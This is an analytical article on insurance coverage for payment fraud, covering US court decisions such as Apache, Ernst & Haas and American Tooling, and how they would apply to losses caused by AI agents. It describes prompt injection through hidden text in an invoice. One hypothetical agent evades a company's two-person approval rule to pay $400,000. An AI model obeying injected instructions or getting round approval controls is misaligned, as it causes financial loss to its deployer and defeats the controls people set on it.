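# Authorised and Unauthorised Acts in Insurance Law, and Losses Caused by AI Agents

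## What crime and cyber policies cover, and what an AI agent is permitted to do

Commercial crime insurance pays a business for money and other property lost through theft or fraud. Most policies distinguish between two kinds of loss that can look alike on a bank statement. In the first, an outsider gets into the company's systems, or poses as the company to its bank, and moves money without anyone at the company agreeing to it. In the second, an outsider tricks an employee into agreeing to send the money. Insurers often pay much less for the second kind, and sometimes nothing.

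Courts, mostly in the United States, have sorted losses into these kinds in a long series of disputes over fraudulent email. Many of these disputes depend on whether somebody authorised the payment or the use of the computer. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as making payments or changing files, with permissions their user has given them. No court appears to have applied these clauses to an AI agent, so any prediction of how they would apply has to rely on the policy wording and on decisions about human clerks.

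### Insuring agreements

A crime policy consists of separate promises to pay, called insuring agreements, each covering one defined kind of loss. The policy's front pages, its declarations, give each agreement its own limit (the most the insurer will pay) and its own retention or deductible (the first part of the loss, which the company bears). A company chooses which agreements to buy and has no cover under the rest.

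Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company's *Government Crime Policy Declarations* show how widely a policy's limits can vary by type of loss. The town of Canton, Connecticut, held this policy from 2021 to 2024, on forms from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wordings for American insurers. The policy covered up to $500,000 for theft by employees, $100,000 for computer and funds transfer fraud, and $15,000 for "false pretenses", meaning a confidence trick on an employee. The deductible for false pretenses was five times the one for computer fraud.

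Employee theft cover pays when an employee unlawfully takes the employer's property, alone or with outsiders. Funds transfer fraud cover pays when someone sends the company's bank a payment instruction in the company's name, without the company's knowledge or consent, and the bank makes the payment.

The wording of computer fraud cover varies more. A crime policy for Dartmouth College's alumni classes, bound with Travelers' *Important Information about Claims Information Line* (2022), contains two definitions. The basic form defines computer fraud as using any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer of money or property. An endorsement (an amendment attached to the policy) replaces that with an intentional, unauthorised and fraudulent entry or change of data directly in a computer system.

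Deception cover pays when an impersonator misleads someone at the company into sending money. Insurers sell it under several names, including "social engineering fraud". Social engineering is the general term for tricking a person into making a payment or giving up access.

If a loss fit more than one agreement, Canton could recover no more than the largest applicable limit. The Travelers policy instead adds the limits together, up to the amount lost, and subtracts only the highest retention. Under either policy, a company can recover more by fitting its loss into an agreement with a high limit, and most of the litigation is about attempts to do so.

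### Cyber and professional liability policies

Crime policies cover the stolen property and little else. PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial Crime Coverage Form* (2015), a trade commentary on the standard wording, gives the example of an employee robbed on the way to pay a deposit on a stadium contract. The policy pays for the stolen cash but not for the income the company loses when the contract goes to someone else.

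Cyber insurance centres on computer systems and covers many costs that a crime policy leaves out. First-party cover pays for the company's own losses, such as the cost of restoring data or income lost while systems are down, and third-party cover pays for claims made by others. The loss need not involve theft. Southwest Airlines, for example, claimed on its cyber policy for a computer failure in July 2016 that disrupted flights for three days and affected about 475,000 customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*.

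Cyber policies, though, often pay little or nothing for money sent to a fraudster. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) reports that many standard cyber policies exclude such transfers because their insurers expect a crime policy to pay. Where cyber policies do cover them, a sublimit (a cap lower than the policy's main limit) often restricts the payment to $250,000 or less. The retention, which is the loss the policyholder bears before cover begins, can exceed the sublimit. The article describes a policy with $100,000 of cover for fraudulent transfers that begins only after $1 million of loss. In *Perry & Perry Builders v. Cowbell Cyber* (2026), a builder had paid $874,863.70 to an impostor in two transfers. The court applied one $250,000 sublimit to all cyber crime loss in the policy period, regardless of the number of transfers,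 according to *Texas Federal Court Applies Single Sublimit to Cyber Crime Loss*.

Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, covers claims by clients that the company's services harmed them. Other policies use exclusions to leave such claims to professional liability insurance. Carlton Fields' *Fifth Circuit Finds Coverage for Untimely Fraudulent Wire Instruction Claim* describes a dispute over a policy that excluded loss connected with services "for or on behalf of others for a fee". The insured, a financial firm, argued that it did not charge its customers for sending wires, and the court left that factual question open for further proceedings.

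*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public materials. It finds that the same AI-related event may be classed as a cyber incident, a technology error or a crime loss. Older policies often neither mention nor exclude AI, and any cover they give for AI losses is called silent cover. A few insurers now sell AI-specific policies, the kind of explicit cover that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends. A company without one has to rely on wording that its insurer wrote with people in mind.

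### How courts read the wording

State law governs most American insurance contracts, so the rules for interpreting them vary somewhat by state. In *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, summarised the Texas rules. Words carry their ordinary meaning unless the policy shows that a technical meaning was intended. If the policy doesn't define a word, judges typically start with dictionaries and then look at how other authorities use it.

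The company must first show that its loss falls within an insuring agreement. If it does, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Who has the burden of proof can decide the case when there is little evidence. If nobody can establish why a piece of software sent a payment, a company that must prove fraud to come within an insuring agreement will fail, and so will an insurer that must prove fraud to rely on an exclusion.

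When the insurer and the policyholder offer different but reasonable readings of a policy, Texas courts construe it strictly against the insurer. This principle is called *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts it forward", because the insurer normally drafts the text. In *Paloma v. Axis* (2025), which the National Law Review discusses, an exclusion began with "any actual or alleged" and later listed "the misappropriation of trade secrets". The Fifth Circuit held that, because of the extra "the", "actual or alleged" did not apply to that item, and endorsed reading unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

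The principle helps only if the wording is ambiguous. A court gives a clear exclusion its plain meaning and owes no deference to the company's preferred reading. So an old clause is not ambiguous merely because its drafters never imagined the kind of loss in dispute.

### Access, transactions and content

"Authorised" is ambiguous in these policies because it can describe access to a system, a transaction, or the content someone enters. Suppose a bookkeeper logs in with her own password to pay a $9,000 invoice that her manager has approved, and types in an account number from a letter that turns out to be forged. The company authorised her access to the system and the transaction, a $9,000 payment to that supplier. It is harder to say whether the company authorised the content, because she entered the false account number on purpose, in the course of her job, believing it to be the supplier's.

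Whether access is authorised, whether a transaction is authorised and whether the data entered is true are separate questions. An intruder with a stolen password has no authorised access, even if every figure he enters is true. An employee who uses her own login to pay a friend has authorised access to the system but no authority to make the payment.

Policy clauses apply "authorised" and "unauthorised" to different things, sometimes within a single document. The standard form in Canton's policy excludes computer fraud by anyone with authorised access to the system. An endorsement also limits the computer fraud cover to an *unauthorised transfer* by someone who has gained *unauthorised access*. Canton's false pretenses cover, by contrast, requires the person deceived to be an employee with authority to transfer money. In the Travelers endorsement, "unauthorized" describes the entry of data,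 so the content of the data matters as well as whether the login was authorised.

Computer security has a similar problem. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) describe how an instruction to send one particular summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. None of these steps enforces the original restriction. Some newer payment systems try to preserve it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. A company with such a record could at least show an insurer what it had agreed to.

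### AI agents, permissions and prompt injection

An AI agent that pays bills is a language model connected to tools. Its deployer, the company that uses it, might give it a login to the accounts system, access to a mailbox and permission to send instructions to the bank. Someone gives it a goal, such as paying this week's invoices. The model reads the mailbox, selects a tool and uses the result to select the next one, until it marks the task as finished.

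Ordinary payment software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An AI agent chooses its own steps and revises them as it goes, so the deployer grants permission before anyone knows what the agent will do with it. Wei and Xiong point out that permission to use an email tool does not settle which emails the agent may send. Limits on each agent may also fail to limit the total, since two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes whom an agent acts for, from delegation, which sets how much authority it receives. A deployer can get the identity right and still give the agent far more authority than the job needs.

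The deployer can write an agent's rules into its instructions, or build them into the payment system so that a forbidden payment fails. If a rule exists only in the instructions, the agent is technically able to break it.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in material the agent will read so that it follows them instead of the user's. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker might put a command in an email, a web page or an invoice, perhaps in white type on a white background. Wei and Xiong describe this as data attempting to act as authority. They connect it to an old problem in computing called the "confused deputy", in which someone without authority induces a program that has it to misuse it. The attacker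 can use the agent's existing access without needing a password.

Filters stop many of these attacks. Leung and colleagues put the filters' accuracy at about 95% on known patterns, but attackers can keep trying. Some designers therefore assume that the model will fail. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may fully control the output of an agent's model, and aims to ensure that a hijacked agent still cannot exceed its delegated authority. Even a system that met this goal would not stop a fraudulent payment within that authority.

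A *deceived agent* causes a loss because an outsider fed it false information or hidden instructions. The outsider might use prompt injection or an ordinary forged invoice, which would fool a person in the same way. A *misaligned agent* pursues something its deployer did not want, with no outsider directing it. Wei and Xiong note that Google DeepMind, in its plans for controlling its own agents, treats potentially misaligned ones as insider threats. A merely *mistaken agent* tries to do what the deployer asked but gets it wrong, such as by reading $4,000.00 as $400,000.

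After a loss, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was misaligned or mistaken. An agent that skipped an approval step may have misread the rule or worked around it, and the bank records would be the same in either case. Only a log of the agent's steps could show which happened, and even the log might be inconclusive.

### A $400,000 loss in three versions

The same company, with the same crime policy, loses $400,000 in each of the following versions.

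In version A, a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails a clerk new bank details. The clerk changes the supplier's record and pays a genuine $400,000 bill into the fraudster's account.

In version B, an AI agent handles the bills. The company has permitted it to read invoices, update suppliers' bank details and make payments. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to send the payment to a different account. The agent follows the instruction and sends $400,000 to the fraudster.

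In version C, the company tells an agent to clear its overdue bills. One bill is for a $400,000 advance payment for goods, which a company rule requires two people to approve. The agent evades the rule and pays, using the login and payment permission the company gave it. The supplier is genuine and the account is the right one, but the supplier has become insolvent. It will not deliver the goods and cannot return the money. No outsider deceived or directed the agent.

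The company's specimen policy takes its figures from the policy in *Blue Compass*. Deception cover has a limit of $100,000 and a retention of $25,000. Computer and funds transfer fraud cover has a limit of $2,000,000 and a retention of $50,000.

The retention comes off the loss before the limit applies, as it does in the Canton and Travelers policies. PropertyCasualty360 works through a $200,000 loss with a $1,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit: the deductible reduces the loss to $199,000, and the company still collects the full $100,000. For a $400,000 loss, the specimen policy gives these results:

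| If the loss falls under | Loss after retention | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception cover | $375,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Computer and funds transfer fraud cover | $350,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Neither | Not applicable | $0 | $400,000 |

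## Whether a payment made by a deceived employee is authorised

In version A of the $400,000 loss, the clerk agreed to pay, but only because a fraudster had lied about whose account it was. If that consent makes the payment authorised, the company collects $100,000 under its deception cover. If consent obtained by a lie doesn't count, the company may instead be able to collect $350,000 under its computer and funds transfer fraud cover.

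American courts disagree about whether a payment made by a deceived employee is authorised, partly because policies are worded differently and partly because judges have read the same wording differently. Most of the leading opinions are also weak authority. Federal appeals courts designate many decisions "not for publication", so with narrow exceptions later courts need not follow them, though lawyers still cite them for their reasoning. When a federal court decides an insurance dispute under state law and the state's courts have not ruled on the point, it must predict how they would rule.

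### The narrow reading of "fraudulently cause a transfer"

A common computer fraud clause covers losses that result directly when someone uses a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer" of money or property. The clause does not contain the word "authorised". Judges introduced the term, most influentially in *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2016), an unpublished opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The opinion does not name any state's law.

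Pestmaster hired a contractor, Priority 1, to pay its payroll taxes. The contractor prepared invoices and, once Pestmaster approved them, transferred the money from Pestmaster's bank account to its own. Priority 1 then spent the money on other things, leaving Pestmaster in debt to the tax authorities. The court read "fraudulently cause a transfer" to require an unauthorised transfer. Because Pestmaster had authorised these transfers, the court found no cover for them under either the computer fraud clause or the funds transfer fraud clause. It sent the claim for two further transfers, totalling $11,991.89, back to the trial court because Pestmaster said it had never authorised them.

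The judges' main reason was that businesses use computers in almost every transaction. They wrote that covering every transfer that involved both a computer and a fraud would turn a crime policy into a "General Fraud" policy, which Pestmaster could not reasonably have expected. They conceded that Travelers could have drafted the clause more narrowly.

Pestmaster, though, agreed to send its money to Priority 1, and Priority 1 received it. The theft came afterwards. So the court did not have to decide whether a company authorises a payment when it is mistaken about who will receive it.

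That question did arise three months later, in the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). In March 2013 a caller told an employee of the oil company Apache that she represented its supplier Petrofac, and that Apache should pay Petrofac into a new bank account. The employee asked for a formal request on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later Apache's accounts department received an email with a signed letter attached. The email came from a domain the criminals had created by adding "ltd" to Petrofac's real one. An Apache employee called the number on the letterhead to verify the request, but the call reached the criminals, who confirmed it. A second employee then approved the change.

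Within a month, Apache had sent £4.3 million (about $7 million) to the new account to pay genuine invoices. It recovered much of this and claimed a remaining loss of about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible.

The trial judge ruled for Apache. He reasoned that the email was a "substantial factor" in the loss despite the confirmation call and the supervisor's approval, and that cover limited to hacking would be "pointless". The Fifth Circuit reversed in an unpublished opinion under Texas law, calling the email "merely incidental to the occurrence of the authorized transfer of money". The court said that Apache paid because it owed money on real invoices, and that it paid the wrong account because it had checked the request badly. The court also adopted the "general fraud" argument from *Pestmaster*, adding that electronic communication was already so widespread when the insurer issued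 the policy in 2012 that almost every fraud would involve it at some point.

Much of this reasoning concerns causation, which is a separate requirement from authorisation. The opinion repeatedly describes the payments as authorised without explaining how Apache could have authorised payment to a thief. Its criticism of Apache's checking doesn't explain this either, because a company that rings the right number and is still fooled has consented to the same extent as Apache did.

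The Fifth Circuit also relied on Texas's preference for giving the same policy wording the same meaning in every state. It found no Texas decision on the phrase, so it surveyed decisions from elsewhere and found them nearly uniform in refusing cover. Few of them resembled Apache's case. In one, a distributor had received an order by fax but released its phone cards only after getting the original paper documents. In another, the insured's employee had submitted more than 100 false loan applications, and the insured made no argument about the clause. A court had found cover for a Connecticut law firm defrauded by email, but it later vacated its decision. Any uniformity had gone by 2018, when the Sixth Circuit found cover in *American Tooling* for payments to a supplier's impersonator.

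### The broad reading in *Ernst & Haas*

In March 2019 an accounts clerk at Ernst & Haas, a Californian property manager, received an email that seemed to come from the firm's founder, with instructions to pay a $50,000 invoice from a company called Zang Investments. She wired the money, and another $150,000 after a second email. When she received a third email, for $470,000, she became suspicious and emailed the real founder, who had requested none of the payments. The firm could not get the $200,000 back.

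The trial judge applied *Pestmaster* and dismissed the firm's claim because the clerk had authorised the bank to send the money. In *Ernst & Haas Management Co. v. Hiscox, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge Lawrence VanDyke. *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email* notes that the court applied California law. Because the opinion is published, it binds federal trial courts in the circuit on this question unless California's own courts decide otherwise.

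According to VanDyke, "initiating a wire transfer is not the same as authorizing a payment". The clerk started the transfers, but nobody with the power to approve them had done so, and the fraudster's email was meant to supply a false approval. VanDyke called the trial judge's reasoning a "faulty circular premise" because it treated the clerk's act of paying as authorisation, even though fraud had induced it. On that reasoning, any such fraud would become authorised once it succeeded, and no company could ever recover for a payment made by a deceived employee.

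The opinion limited *Pestmaster* to embezzlement but did not overrule it. As an unpublished decision, *Pestmaster* was not binding. The contractor in that case stole money it had permission to receive, whereas Zang never had permission to receive anything from Ernst. VanDyke suggested that the cases would have been comparable if Ernst had authorised its clerk to pay someone $200,000 and she had stolen part of it. FBM's *Crime Insurance for Social Engineering Thefts*, which takes the policyholders' side, overstates the change when it describes the court as "repudiating" its earlier ruling.

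Clark Hill's *Causeation for Concern* (2022), which takes the insurers' side, called the decision "not as bad as many think". The decision's limits give that view some support. The court was reviewing a dismissal, so it assumed that Ernst's account was true, and it sent the case back. It interpreted a 2012 policy and left open whether a more restrictive 2019 version applied instead. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case on March 7, 2022, according to Miller Nash's *The Ninth Circuit Hooks a California Policyholder Win* (2022), so the opinion stands.

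The distinction between initiating and authorising a payment has another limit that matters for version A. It works best when the fraudster impersonates the person whose approval the company requires, and helps less when that person actually gives approval. Ernst owed Zang nothing, whereas Apache was paying real debts in the right amounts, and its own managers had approved the change of account.

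A federal trial court in Alaska nonetheless relied on *Ernst & Haas* soon afterwards. The city of Unalaska had followed false payment instructions that seemed to come from a regular supplier, and its remaining loss was $515,631.67, according to vLex's *City of Unalaska v. National Union*. The court found that the policy covered the loss. Troutman's *WTF?!* (2022) reports that the court accepted that computers are ubiquitous but held that this did not change how a reasonable layperson would understand "use of a computer", which includes sending email. The insurer appealed, but the parties dropped the appeal in October 2022, according to Law360's *City of Unalaska v. National Union Fire Insurance Company* (2022). The Ninth Circuit therefore never reviewed the extension of *Ernst & Haas* to genuine debts.

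In *G&G Oil Co. of Indiana, Inc. v. Continental Western Insurance Co.* (2021), Indiana's Supreme Court read "fraudulently cause a transfer" broadly, as "to obtain by trick". Hackers had locked G&G Oil's computers, and the company, after consulting the FBI, paid a ransom of four bitcoins worth nearly $35,000. The court did not require the transfer to be unauthorised, and G&G Oil had clearly decided to pay. When the insurer argued that the payment was voluntary, the court replied that it was voluntary only in the sense that G&G Oil made it consciously, and that it looked more like a payment made under duress. The decision carries extra weight because a state's highest court was interpreting its own state's law, though a ransom victim, unlike a deceived employee, knows that it is paying a criminal.

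### Payments made "without knowledge or consent"

Funds transfer fraud cover usually requires that something happened without the company's knowledge or consent, and some computer fraud clauses use the same words. This wording gives the insurer a firmer basis for the narrow reading, because judges do not have to read the requirement into the policy. But it is hard to work out what the company must have been unaware of.

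The accounting firm Taylor & Lieberman managed its clients' bank accounts. A fraudster got into one client's email and sent the firm two requests, one to transfer $94,280 to Malaysia and the other to transfer $98,485 to Singapore. An employee made both transfers and confirmed each by replying to the client's email address. A third request came from a different address, so she telephoned the client and discovered the fraud. The firm recovered some of the money but lost nearly $100,000.

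The firm's policy covered fraudulent instructions to a bank to transfer money "without an Insured Organization's knowledge or consent". In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that the policy did not cover the loss. The firm did not know that the emails were fraudulent, but "it did know about the wire transfers", according to the decision as quoted in Blaneys Fidelity Blog's *Ninth Circuit Finds No Coverage Under Crime Policy for Client Funds Lost* (2017). The emails also went to the firm, not to a bank as the policy required. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Holds Business Email Scam Not Covered Under Standard Crime Policy* notes that the decision is unpublished, and *No Crime Coverage for Social Engineering Fraud* states that the court applied California law.

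The Fifth Circuit defended this approach most fully in *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021). In October 2017, Mississippi Silicon's chief financial officer received an email, apparently from a regular supplier, with new bank details and a signed letter. The fraudsters had gained access to Mississippi Silicon's email system, so they were able to include earlier correspondence between the two companies. The company then made two payments totalling about $1.025 million under its three-step procedure for large transfers. The chief financial officer started each transfer online, another employee confirmed it on the bank's website, and the chief operating officer approved it by telephone.

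Axis paid $100,000, the limit of the policy's social engineering cover. Mississippi Silicon wanted the $1 million limit of its computer transfer fraud cover, which applied to fraud that caused a transfer "without the Insured Entity's knowledge or consent". It argued that this meant without knowledge of the fraud, and that it had known only about the payments. The Fifth Circuit, applying Mississippi law in an unpublished opinion, held that the phrase referred to the transfer, which the company knew about because three employees had approved it. The judges reasoned that if Axis had meant ignorance of the fraud, it would have written that. The cover was for cases in which "a computer itself is tricked" into sending money without the company's knowledge. The court did not have to consider whether software can know or consent to anything.

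Two years later the same court, applying Texas law, ruled for the policyholder in *Valero Title Incorporated v. RLI Insurance Company* (2023), an unpublished opinion. One judge, Willett, sat on both panels. Valero Title handled money for property transactions. One of its employees was emailing a lender about repaying a loan when a fraudster joined the exchange, posing as the lender's employee, and supplied false account details. The Valero employee instructed the company's bank to send $250,945.31, and the money went to the fraudster.

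She knew about the transfer just as well as the officers of Mississippi Silicon had known about theirs. The difference was in the wording. Valero's policy covered two kinds of written instruction to a bank:

- Clause A covered an instruction "issued by you" that someone else had "forged or altered" without Valero's knowledge or consent.
- Clause B covered an instruction that only appeared to come from Valero and that someone had fraudulently issued without Valero's knowledge or consent.

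Clause A requires the company to be unaware of the forging or altering, so knowing about the payment does not rule out cover. RLI, the insurer, argued that an instruction Valero had itself issued and approved could not be forged. The Fifth Circuit replied that this reading would make clause B redundant, because clause A would then cover the same cases. If a thief intercepts and rewrites a genuine instruction on its way from Valero to the bank, the bank acts on an instruction that only appears to be Valero's, which is the situation clause B describes. For the two clauses to cover different things, the forgery in clause A must take place before the company issues the instruction.

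RLI could fairly argue that nobody forged Valero's instruction, because the employee wrote it herself after reading a false message. The court answered that her instruction repeated the account details the fraudster had supplied. In effect, the judges distinguished the payment to the lender, which Valero had approved, from the account details, which the fraudster had altered without Valero's knowledge.

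Ernst & Haas also won on its funds transfer fraud clause, for the same grammatical reason. The clause covered instructions that the company received, purportedly from an employee, but that someone else had sent without the company's or the employee's knowledge or consent. Ernst's clerk knew about the payment but did not know who had sent the email. The clause would not help in version A because the fraudster there posed as a supplier.

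| Decision | Law applied | Published? | Words in dispute | Successful party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pestmaster* (2016) | Not stated | No | "fraudulently cause a transfer" | Insurer, except on $11,991.89 sent back |
| *Apache* (2016) | Texas | No | "fraudulently cause a transfer" | Insurer |
| *Taylor & Lieberman* (2017) | California | No | Instructions to a bank "without … knowledge or consent" | Insurer |
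| *Mississippi Silicon* (2021) | Mississippi | No | Transfer "without … knowledge or consent" | Insurer |
| *G&G Oil* (2021) | Indiana | Yes | "fraudulently cause a transfer" | Neither; sent back |
| *Ernst & Haas* (2022) | California | Yes | "fraudulently cause a transfer"; email sent "without … knowledge or consent" | Policyholder, on the facts alleged |
| *Valero Title* (2023) | Texas | No | Forging "without your knowledge or consent" | Policyholder |

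### Testing the narrow argument

The narrow argument can be set out in three premises:

1. The cover applies only to transfers that the company did not authorise.
2. An employee with the power to make payments authorises a transfer for the company by deciding to make it.
3. The authorisation stands even if the employee decided because of a lie about who would receive the money.

If all three are true, a payment made by a deceived employee falls outside the cover.

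Whether the cover is limited to unauthorised transfers depends on the policy. Canton's endorsement includes the words "unauthorised transfer", and a policy like Mississippi Silicon's has much the same effect. A clause that refers only to "fraudulently" causing a transfer contains no such limit. In ordinary English, someone who tricks a clerk into paying has fraudulently caused the payment, and the Indiana court read the phrase that way. When a policy has only this wording, the first premise therefore needs other support. The court in *Pestmaster* based it on the concern that the policy would otherwise cover fraud in general.

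The premise about employees is strongest for people like Mississippi Silicon's chief operating officer, whose approval was the company's. It is weaker for Ernst's clerk, who could send money but whom the company expected to do so on real instructions. A company can give someone the means to pay without agreeing to every payment that person makes. *Apache* and *Mississippi Silicon* would still have come out the same way if their judges had accepted this distinction, because the real decision-makers approved both changes.

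The premise about lies is the hardest to assess. A company that sends money knows the amount, the date and the account number, but it may not know who owns the account. Mississippi Silicon knew it was paying about $1.025 million into a particular account, but wrongly believed it was paying its supplier. Whether it "knew of the transfer" depends on whether the transfer is a payment to that account or a payment to the account's owner.

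The policy described the transfer as one to a "person, place, or account beyond the Insured Entity's control". The company knew the account but was wrong about the person. The Fifth Circuit did not discuss this. It reasoned that Axis could have referred to knowledge of the fraud in the policy. But Axis could also have excluded any payment that an employee knowingly made, so this argument supports either side. Mississippi law would have resolved any ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

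The insurer has a better argument based on the word "knowledge". In everyday usage, something done "without my knowledge or consent" is something I neither knew about nor agreed to. Trickery may well undermine consent, as a federal court in New York said in *Medidata* (2017), where the company's consent "was only obtained by trick". But it is harder to see how trickery makes an employee unaware of a payment she is making herself. So if the phrase clearly refers to the transfer, the narrow reading still holds even if the lie means she did not consent. If the phrase refers to a forgery or a false email, as in *Valero Title*, her awareness of the payment does not matter. The insurer cannot use this argument if the policy does not contain the phrase.

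The broad reading leaves some frauds uncovered, which weakens the objection that it creates a "general fraud" policy. It excludes losses caused by a contractor who receives money with permission and then misuses it, as in *Pestmaster*, and by a confidence trick carried out face to face without a computer. It also does not cover every computer crime. In *G&G Oil*, the Indiana court required the company to prove that the ransomware attack involved a trick, because a hacker who entered an unprotected system might not have tricked anyone.

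These exceptions may not matter much in practice. Most people who set out to defraud a company now will write to it electronically, and the judges in *Apache* were right that this had become normal by 2012. The broad reading therefore makes computer fraud cover very wide. The narrow reading still covers thieves who break into systems and move money themselves, so it does not make the cover worthless, contrary to what the trial judge in *Apache* feared. Since the clause has some effect on either reading, the "general fraud" argument depends on how much cover an insurer is likely to have meant to sell. That argument is a reason to prefer the narrow meaning if the words allow it. But it does not put the missing word "unauthorised" into the clause, and it conflicts with the principle of reading doubtful wording in the policyholder's favour.

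Insurers can also address the problem in the policy wording. Cachet, a payroll payments company, alleged that two firms with permission to upload files to its system had caused losses of over $40 million by uploading fraudulent ones. In *Cachet Financial Services v. Berkley Insurance Company* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let part of the claim proceed because the words "fraudulent entry" were ambiguous and California law resolves ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. The insurers then relied on an exclusion for losses from an employee or a bank acting on a payment instruction that "proves to be fraudulent". In *Cachet Financial Services v. Berkley Insurance Company* (2026), the court held that this exclusion was clear and that Cachet could recover nothing. Both decisions were unpublished and applied California law. Cachet objected that the exclusion made the cover illusory, but the judges replied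 that cover with only narrow uses is still cover, and that Cachet could have judged whether it was likely to benefit. They did not need to decide whether anyone had authorised the payments.

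## When a fraud directly causes a loss

Even if a court accepts that a fraudster caused a company's payment, the loss may still not be covered, because computer fraud and funds transfer fraud clauses usually cover only loss "resulting directly from" the fraud or "directly caused by" it. In version A of the $400,000 loss, the clerk read a false email, changed the supplier's record and paid the bill. An insurer can argue that the loss resulted directly from the clerk's actions and only indirectly from the email. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Apache*.

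### Immediate cause and proximate cause

Courts have used two tests for whether a loss is "direct". Under the immediate test, the loss must follow the fraud with nothing in between. The Eleventh Circuit applied this test in *Interactive Communications International, Inc., et al v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018), requiring a loss to follow "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption".

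Under the proximate test, a fraud can directly cause a loss even if several steps separate the two, provided those steps were natural and foreseeable consequences of the fraud. Only an independent event that the wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen breaks the chain of causation.

Suppose a fraudster emails false bank details on Monday and a manager approves the payment on Thursday. Under the immediate test, the approval is a human decision between the email and the loss, so the insurer has a defence. Under the proximate test, the approval rarely matters, because obtaining it was the purpose of the email. To break the chain of causation, the manager would have to do something far less expected, such as discovering the fraud and sending the money anyway.

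The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that as recently as 2012 a clear majority of jurisdictions required an immediate link between the fraud and the loss, but that there has since been a shift towards proximate cause. The two tests are also more similar than their names suggest. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that *Black's Law Dictionary* gives "direct cause" as another name for proximate cause. Much therefore depends on how a court counts the steps between the fraud and the loss, and on which event it starts from.

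### Whether an employee's approval breaks the chain

American Tooling Center, a Michigan company that makes stamping dies for the car industry, bought some of its dies from a Chinese supplier, Shanghai YiFeng. It paid for each order in four stages, and before each payment employees checked that YiFeng had done the necessary work. The treasurer, Gary Gizinski, then chose which bills to pay that week and typed the payment details into the bank's website. The assistant comptroller logged in separately to approve the transfer.

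On March 18, 2015, Gizinski emailed YiFeng to ask for its outstanding invoices. Someone intercepted the message and replied from a domain containing "yifeng-rnould" instead of "yifeng-mould", where the "rn" looked like an "m". On March 27 the impostor wrote that American Tooling should pay into a different account because of an audit. YiFeng had changed its bank details before, and American Tooling had no procedure for checking such changes.

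After the first payment, the impostor claimed that new bank rules had stopped the money from being credited, promised to return it, and supplied another account. Gizinski paid again, and the impostor used the same trick twice more. By the time the real YiFeng asked for its money, American Tooling had sent $834,107.76 to the impostor. American Tooling then paid YiFeng about half of what it owed, and the two companies agreed that the other half would depend on the insurance claim.

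In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2017), Judge John Corbett O'Meara of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the insurer, Travelers. He took "direct" to mean "immediate" and listed what came between the emails and the loss. American Tooling had verified YiFeng's progress, authorised the transfers, and initiated them without checking the new account. He also noted that nobody had hacked the company's computers.

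The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed the district judge in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), a published opinion under Michigan law. Judge Karen Nelson Moore found a Michigan appeal decision that defined a direct loss as one with an "immediate" or "proximate" cause. Travelers preferred the narrower "direct is direct" approach, which the Sixth Circuit had used for bonds covering dishonest employees. Moore did not choose between the two tests because she thought the loss was direct under either.

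She gave two reasons why the employees' steps did not matter. First, the emails had induced every step, so the steps formed a single stage that ended when the money left. Second, under the policy's definition, the computer fraud lasted until the transfer, when the company lost its money.

The better argument relies on the policy's definition of computer fraud as using a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer", which means the fraud is not complete until the money moves. On this reading, the approvals take place during the fraud, and nothing separates the completed transfer from the loss. The claim that the emails induced every step is weaker, because American Tooling would have checked YiFeng's progress and paid the genuine invoices anyway, and the emails changed only where the money went. A judge who traces events from the email's arrival, as O'Meara did, can fairly find several human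 decisions before the loss.

In *Ernst & Haas*, the Ninth Circuit followed *American Tooling* and found no intervening event when a clerk deceived by an email wired $200,000. VanDyke thought this loss was arguably more direct than American Tooling's, because American Tooling had owed and approved the exact amounts it sent. Clark Hill objects that the court focused on whether the loss resulted directly from the clerk's wire request, rather than on the more difficult link between the email and the request.

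In the city of Unalaska's case, the insurer argued that the loss was "temporally remote" from the emails and that independent decisions not involving the fraudster came between the two. The court rejected this argument too, according to National Law Review's *Court Does Not Beat Around Bush*.

### Whose loss it is

Travelers also argued that the loss wasn't direct because American Tooling already owed YiFeng the $834,000. American Tooling lost nothing by paying the impostor, it said, and suffered a loss only later, when it agreed to pay YiFeng as well. The Sixth Circuit answered with an analogy. If Alex takes out a five-dollar bill to pay a debt to Blair, and Casey snatches it before she can hand it over, Casey has caused Alex a direct loss even though Alex owed Blair the money.

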